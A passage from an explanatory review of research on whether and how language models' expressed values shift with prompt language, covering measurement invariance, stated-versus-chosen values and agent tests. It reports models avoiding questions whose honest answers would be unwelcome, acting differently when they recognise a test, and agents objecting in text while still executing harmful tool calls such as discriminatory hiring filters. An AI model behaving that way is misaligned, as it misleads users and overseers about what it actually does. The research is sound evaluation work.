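| Science and technology | 48% | +15.0 points |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −30.5 points |

The models agreed with one another more than people do on corruption, religion, and science and technology. Their consensus usually matched people's on corruption and religion, but often differed from it on science and technology. They had no comparable consensus on happiness. An average score for cultural alignment would not distinguish a shared answer that differs from people's from no shared answer.

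Some of the models' agreement may come from the set-up, because six prompts to one model are not six independent respondents. The formula for competence also ignores the sign of a respondent's score. Suppose two people give one set of answers and two others give exactly the opposite. The strongest pattern has a share of 100%, and all four people get the top score even though the group is evenly divided. Researchers should therefore check the signs before they call a pattern a consensus.

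The study varied countries, not prompt languages, but its theory would also suit comparisons between languages. A researcher could treat each rewording of a questionnaire as a respondent. If a model's answers to the Spanish versions share no strong pattern, the model has no single Spanish profile to compare with its English one.

### Does an item measure the same thing in both languages?

Averaging over wordings does not remove an error that every Spanish version shares, as could happen if a translator always used a word for "follow" that sounds closer to "obey". Levy Yeyati and colleagues looked for such errors before they saw any answers, and marked ten of the 62 Spanish statements as different in meaning from the English. Leaving these out did not change the direction of any robust Spanish shift. *AIPsychoBench* (2025), which tests models in eight languages, uses machine translation, and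 two researchers checked a sample, so errors outside the sample could remain.

Even a correct translation may work differently. Psychologists call the required property measurement invariance, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) defines it as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Here X is the answer, ξ is the underlying trait, y is its strength, F is the distribution of answers, and g is the group, which is the language when languages are compared. The equation means that respondents who hold a value equally strongly must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever language they use.

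Suppose the average answer to an item about conformity is 3.0 + 0.5*y* in English and 3.4 + 0.5*y* in Spanish, where *y* is the strength of conformity. When *y* is 2, the average answers are 4.0 and 4.4, and the difference comes entirely from the item. Because the slopes are equal, the item can still show how conformity relates to other values within each language. Comparing averages between languages also requires equal intercepts, which here are 3.0 and 3.4.

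Using several items per value can help to identify a faulty item. If Spanish answers are higher by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 on three conformity items, the value may well differ between languages. If they are higher by 0.0, 0.1 and 1.4, the third item is suspect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that models' scores differ by 5–20% between translations of the same item, and treats this as a failure of invariance. But a model that really expressed different values in each language could produce the same figures.

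Human surveys do not always pass this test either. Didenko and colleagues cite Sokolov, who analysed Welzel's index of emancipative values, built from the World Values Survey, and found that only the part about reproductive choice was comparable across countries. Welzel and others consider strict invariance too demanding, while their critics reply that ignoring it distorts conclusions. A model's measured distance from Egyptian or Swedish opinion may therefore include errors in the human figures as well as in the model's.

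Models also answer reversed items inconsistently. These are items where agreement indicates less of a trait. Someone who agrees that children should follow their parents' wishes will usually disagree that children should ignore those wishes. Didenko and colleagues report that Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Average ratings on ordinary and reversed items were negatively correlated in people (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should be, but positively correlated in models (0.61 to 0.81), so models that agreed more with ordinary items also tended to agree more with reversed ones. If a model agrees more readily in Spanish than in English, a questionnaire without reversed items will make its values look stronger in Spanish.

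### Checks for a sound study

A sound study of how prompt language affects a model's values reports:

- the difference between languages alongside the differences from rewording, reordering, resampling and changing the format within each language
- several wordings per language, with the spread across them as well as the average
- results with the options in each order, and with and without a neutral answer
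- the number of different questions, not just the number of responses
- at least two independent translations, and native speakers' judgements of any changes in meaning
- results for each item, including reversed ones
- free-text answers to the same questions, with their length in each language
- the share of refusals and unusable answers in each language
- which analyses the researchers planned before they saw the data

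## What can a model's text reveal about its values?

Suppose a language effect passes all of these checks. Over many wordings, formats and translations, a model sides with the grown child about a career in 70% of its English answers and 50% of its Spanish ones (invented figures). The difference is then real, but at least three explanations fit it:

- The model has a lasting disposition to give family duty more weight in Spanish. It should then favour the parents in other Spanish tasks too, such as planning a family's budget.
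- The model predicts what a Spanish speaker would write. Its answers should then change if the prompt suggests a different kind of writer.
- Safety tuning taught the model a phrase in English, such as "only you can decide", and taught it less thoroughly in Spanish. Whoever scores the answers may count the phrase as support for autonomy, even if the advice is otherwise the same.

Further experiments could separate these explanations. The table shows what each one predicts about the gap between English and Spanish.

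| Change to the experiment | Lasting disposition | Prediction of speakers | Uneven safety wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Spanish prompt suggests a writer who prizes independence | Mostly stays | Shrinks | Stays |
| The model has to act on its choice instead of writing advice | Stays | Could stay or shrink | Shrinks |
| The same model answers before safety tuning | Could be present or absent | Already present | Absent |

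More than one explanation may apply to the same model, and researchers disagree about which of them would count as a difference in values.

### Values as patterns of behaviour

On one view, a value priority is a pattern in what a model does. People judge one another this way when they call someone a loyal friend for lending friends money, helping them move house and visiting them in hospital, and no brain scan could show that they were wrong. Similarly, if a model favours parents in Spanish across advice, stories and plans, it has that priority in Spanish, whatever mechanism produces it. Text is direct evidence on this view, because writing is most of what a chat assistant does. Even a prediction of what Spanish speakers would write could amount to a priority if it shaped the model's behaviour widely enough, though a stock phrase that left the advice unchanged would not.

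Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They define preferences as dispositions to choose, which lets them set aside whether models are conscious. They criticise an earlier study for telling a model that it controlled a runaway trolley and treating its answer as a real choice. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start the one they chose.

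When choosing between two questions, all 20 models tended to avoid those to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. The average effect was 310 Elo points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A questionnaire about honesty would probably miss this, since a model can endorse honesty and still prefer other questions. But the result may not apply to ordinary use, because most users don't give a model a choice of questions.

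Patterns of action also need interpreting, and it is easier to agree on what an agent did than on which value it served. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web search. Three judge models described the same 408 records of agents at work, first by 23 habits, such as whether the agent asks the user questions, and then by Schwartz's ten values. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement was 0.718 for the habits and 0.383 for the values.

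### Many perspectives in one model

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* that a model cannot have a single value profile. It is trained on text by a huge number of people with different values, and it learns to continue text written from any of their perspectives. Every prompt brings out one of these perspectives, even if it doesn't mention values, so there is no neutral prompt that would reveal the model's own. The language of the prompt helps determine which perspective appears.

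Their evidence comes mainly from a ChatGPT model released in March 2023. They gave it Schwartz's portrait questionnaire in contexts unrelated to values. Short conversations about topics such as chess, grammar and jokes significantly changed its scores on all ten values. ChatGPT also scored lower on benevolence, universalism and self-direction when the questions appeared as C++ code than in a chat. Even the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles on music genres, such as jazz and gospel, affected its scores on every value except power.

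The researchers also measured how well models adopt a perspective on request. They rescaled each model's scores to between 0 and 1, then took its average for the values it was told to prioritise and subtracted its average for the other values. If a model told to prioritise power and achievement averages 0.9 on those and 0.3 on the rest (invented figures), the result is 0.6. GPT-3.5 reached 0.68 on Schwartz's questionnaire, while several older models stayed near 0.

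If a paragraph about jazz and a Spanish prompt both select a perspective, we have no more reason to regard the values a model expresses in Spanish as its own than those it expresses after the jazz paragraph. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) takes a related position, treating cultural patterns in a model's output as regularities that arise from training and deployment rather than beliefs the model has internalised.

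Newer models have some stable characteristics. Song and colleagues built profiles of 18 models from their habits on everyday tasks, and each model's profile remained recognisable when it was built from an entirely different set of tasks. A model trained on another's records kept much of its original profile. This is evidence that a model's behaviour does not depend entirely on the prompt. But a model could always state its assumptions, one of the habits in the study, and still express different views on family duty in different contexts.

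Kovač and colleagues recommend studying how a model's expressed values change across contexts, so researchers don't have to decide which context shows the real ones. For the career question, a researcher would report separately how often the model favours the parents in Spanish when the user is a worried mother, a student or a novelist, instead of giving a single Spanish average.

### Values as internal states

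A third position is that values are internal states that cause behaviour, so text shows them only indirectly. Two clerks may write identical letters refusing a bribe, one from conviction and the other because a supervisor reads the letters. Someone who read only the letters could not predict that the clerks will behave differently once the supervisor leaves. The concern is greater for language models because tuning rewards the text itself, so a model can learn to produce approved answers without any general tendency to act on them.

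*Do LLMs Have Values?* infers a model's values from its answers, and defines them as a "latent and stable preference structure" that the model's judgements reflect across contexts. Part of its evidence comes from a task in which models predict the emoji that goes with a tweet. Consistency, meaning how often a model repeated its most frequent answer, exceeded accuracy by 0.39 for GPT-4o and by 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers regard this as a sign of stable preferences beneath the variation. But a system with no values can also be more consistent than accurate, such as a spelling checker that always makes the same mistake.

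Researchers can get more direct evidence by changing a suspected cause. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests how editing an agent's reasoning text or internal activations affects its actions in a simple grid world. For the career question, a researcher could weaken an internal direction for family duty while the model works in Spanish. If the model's advice and actions both moved towards those it produces in English, a lasting disposition would be the most likely explanation.

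However, researchers find such directions by comparing texts they have already labelled as dutiful or undutiful. They need behaviour to identify what an internal state represents, so studying a model's internal states doesn't replace reading what it writes.

### UniVaR's value factor

UniVaR assumes that a model has value factors separate from its wording and style. This assumption fits the internal-state position best, although UniVaR processes only text. Cahyawijaya and colleagues also assume that these factors differ from language to language, because earlier studies found that models' answers changed with language. But any of the three explanations of the career gap, including the stock phrase, would produce such a change.

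The other two positions raise different problems. If every prompt selects a perspective, there is no obvious reason to distinguish value IDs only by language, and ChatGPT answering in C++ format should have its own. If values are patterns of behaviour, UniVaR doesn't need hidden factors, but its distances must correspond to differences in what the answers recommend.

UniVaR can help researchers explore how models differ, but it is not a benchmark of adequate alignment. No region of its map marks acceptable values. Two sources may be close together because both give good advice or both give the same bad advice, and a source's distance from English does not make it wrong. To test for adequate alignment, someone would first have to decide what counts as adequate in each language.

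### Stated values and choices

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values that models state with the actions they choose. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as family and religion, to make 132 scenarios. In each scenario, they generated one action in line with each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory and one against it, which gave 14,784 actions. They had seven models rate their agreement with each value in each scenario and, in a separate task, choose between the two actions. They averaged the results of eight prompts per task.

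The stated value and the chosen action conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. The main measure in the study, an F1 score, makes the gap look wider. It was 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, the best model, and 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo, the worst. An invented example with 100 cases shows how both kinds of figure can be right:

| | Chooses the action for the value | Chooses the action against it |
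| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the value | 75 | 8 |
| Disagrees with the value | 7 | 10 |

The statement and the action match in 85 cases. But the F1 score counts only matching disagreements as successes, so it is 2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 8 + 7), or 0.57. If the two tasks were unrelated, about 29 cases would conflict instead of 15. So in this example, stated values are informative but far from reliable.

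Some of the conflicts may arise because the actions misrepresent the values they are meant to express. Twenty-seven annotators with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90 actions and judged 88% correct. If 12% of all the actions are wrong, these errors could account for much of a 15% conflict rate.

The gap also varied by country. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. Its largest gap for the Philippines was on "choosing own goals", the value at stake for the grown child, but its gap on that value was small for the United States. A model's stated support for autonomy may therefore predict its choices less well in scenarios set in one country than in another. The study varied the scenario's country, not the prompt language, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of languages.

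*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares the values models state with the choices they make. Five American and five Chinese models completed a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and answered 15,000 questions based on 3,000 situations that people described on Reddit, including career and family problems. Each question offered four actions that served different Schwartz values. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices averaged 0.32 for the models. It was 0.41 for 47 people in the United States, so people also show a gap between stated values and choices.

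The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between their value profiles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, but the average human profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models', so the way the actions were written may be another reason. If the actions written for benevolence are usually sensible advice and those written for power are not, people and models will choose benevolence regardless of how much they value power. This may also partly explain the low correlation with the questionnaire.

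The gap between stated and chosen values also depends on whether models are allowed to give neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values they preferred in the abstract, then gave them dilemmas involving conflicts among 16 values. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both tasks, the rank correlation between its stated priorities and those shown by its choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its clearer preferences counted. When models could be neutral in both tasks, many correlations dropped to around zero or below.

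These choices are still hypothetical, and the model only has to select an answer. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) argues that Shen and colleagues' method, which names a value in the prompt and offers fixed options, cannot capture gaps in open dialogue. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) adds that single questions do not show whether a model keeps the values a prompt assigns it throughout a long interaction, especially when others disagree with it.

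Mahajan and colleagues also cite a study by Salecha and colleagues, which found that models, like people, tend to give socially desirable answers in surveys. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. This is a bigger problem for questionnaires than for samples of ordinary use, because questionnaires are easy to recognise and most users' requests are not tests.

### When a model can act

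Researchers can compare what a model writes with what it does by testing it as an agent. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 108 unethical workplace requests in five languages and gave them 21 ordinary tools to use in a simulation. In one request, a user complains about maternity leave and wants the hiring system to show only male candidates. A model can object to this in its reply and still set the filter.

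Of roughly 16,800 responses in which a model made a substantive tool call, about 1,440 (8.57%) combined a harmful call with a refusal or an ethical objection. Someone who saw only the text could easily have counted these responses as safe. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the responses. One of the researchers checked 83 Portuguese cases and agreed with only two thirds of the labels that marked this combination.

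The models' actions also varied with language. When the system prompt told them to refuse unethical requests, 14 of the 30 took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, four did so less often, and 12 showed no difference. Llama 3.1 8B took harmful actions in 1.23% of English cases and 40.22% of Hindi cases. Either less effective safety tuning in Hindi or poor comprehension of Hindi would explain this. The requests were also machine-translated from Portuguese, and bilingual speakers did not systematically check the translations.

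A model's actions depend on context, just as its text does. Without the ethical instructions, the overall rate of harmful actions rose from 2.76% to 13.64%. So although a model's tool calls are better evidence than its statements about what it will do, they don't reveal a fixed profile of values either.

An agent may take different steps in different languages even on tasks that involve no conflict of values. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) compared the sequences of tool calls that models planned for the same tasks in 41 languages. With randomness set as low as possible, the plans of four larger models had an average similarity of 0.837 between two runs in the same language and 0.606 between runs in different languages. The models therefore kept about 72% of their usual consistency when the language changed (0.606/0.837). That percentage overstates how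 much stayed the same, because even unrelated sequences are more than half alike by chance. One reason for the differences is that agents often translate a task into English first. The tools were never run, so the study shows only what the models planned.

Observing an agent is a more reliable way to learn how it behaves than asking it. In Song and colleagues' study, models' descriptions of themselves matched what they most often did for only about half of the 23 habits.

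### Which claims the text supports

If a model favours the parents more often in Spanish across a good sample of questions, Spanish speakers who ask it similar questions will read more advice that favours parents. This is true whichever of the three explanations is correct, and it matters because people may act on the advice. Anthropic's finding that Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian supports a similar claim about what users read in those languages. A developer can decide that such a difference is unfair and try to correct it without settling what the model's values are.

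The claim applies only to the model version, settings and kinds of question in the sample. It doesn't show that the model would favour parents in a short story or after a long argument with the user. It is also not evidence that the model believes in family duty.

A model's text is least reliable as evidence of what the model would do if it could act. An agent that manages a Spanish-speaking family's email might find the daughter's unsent application to a music school, due at midnight. It could submit the application, remind her, tell her parents or do nothing. The model's career advice is some evidence of which it would choose, but its instructions, its tools and its caution about acting without permission may matter more. A developer who wants to know what the agent would do should test it in a simulated inbox, several times in each language, and check which messages it sends.
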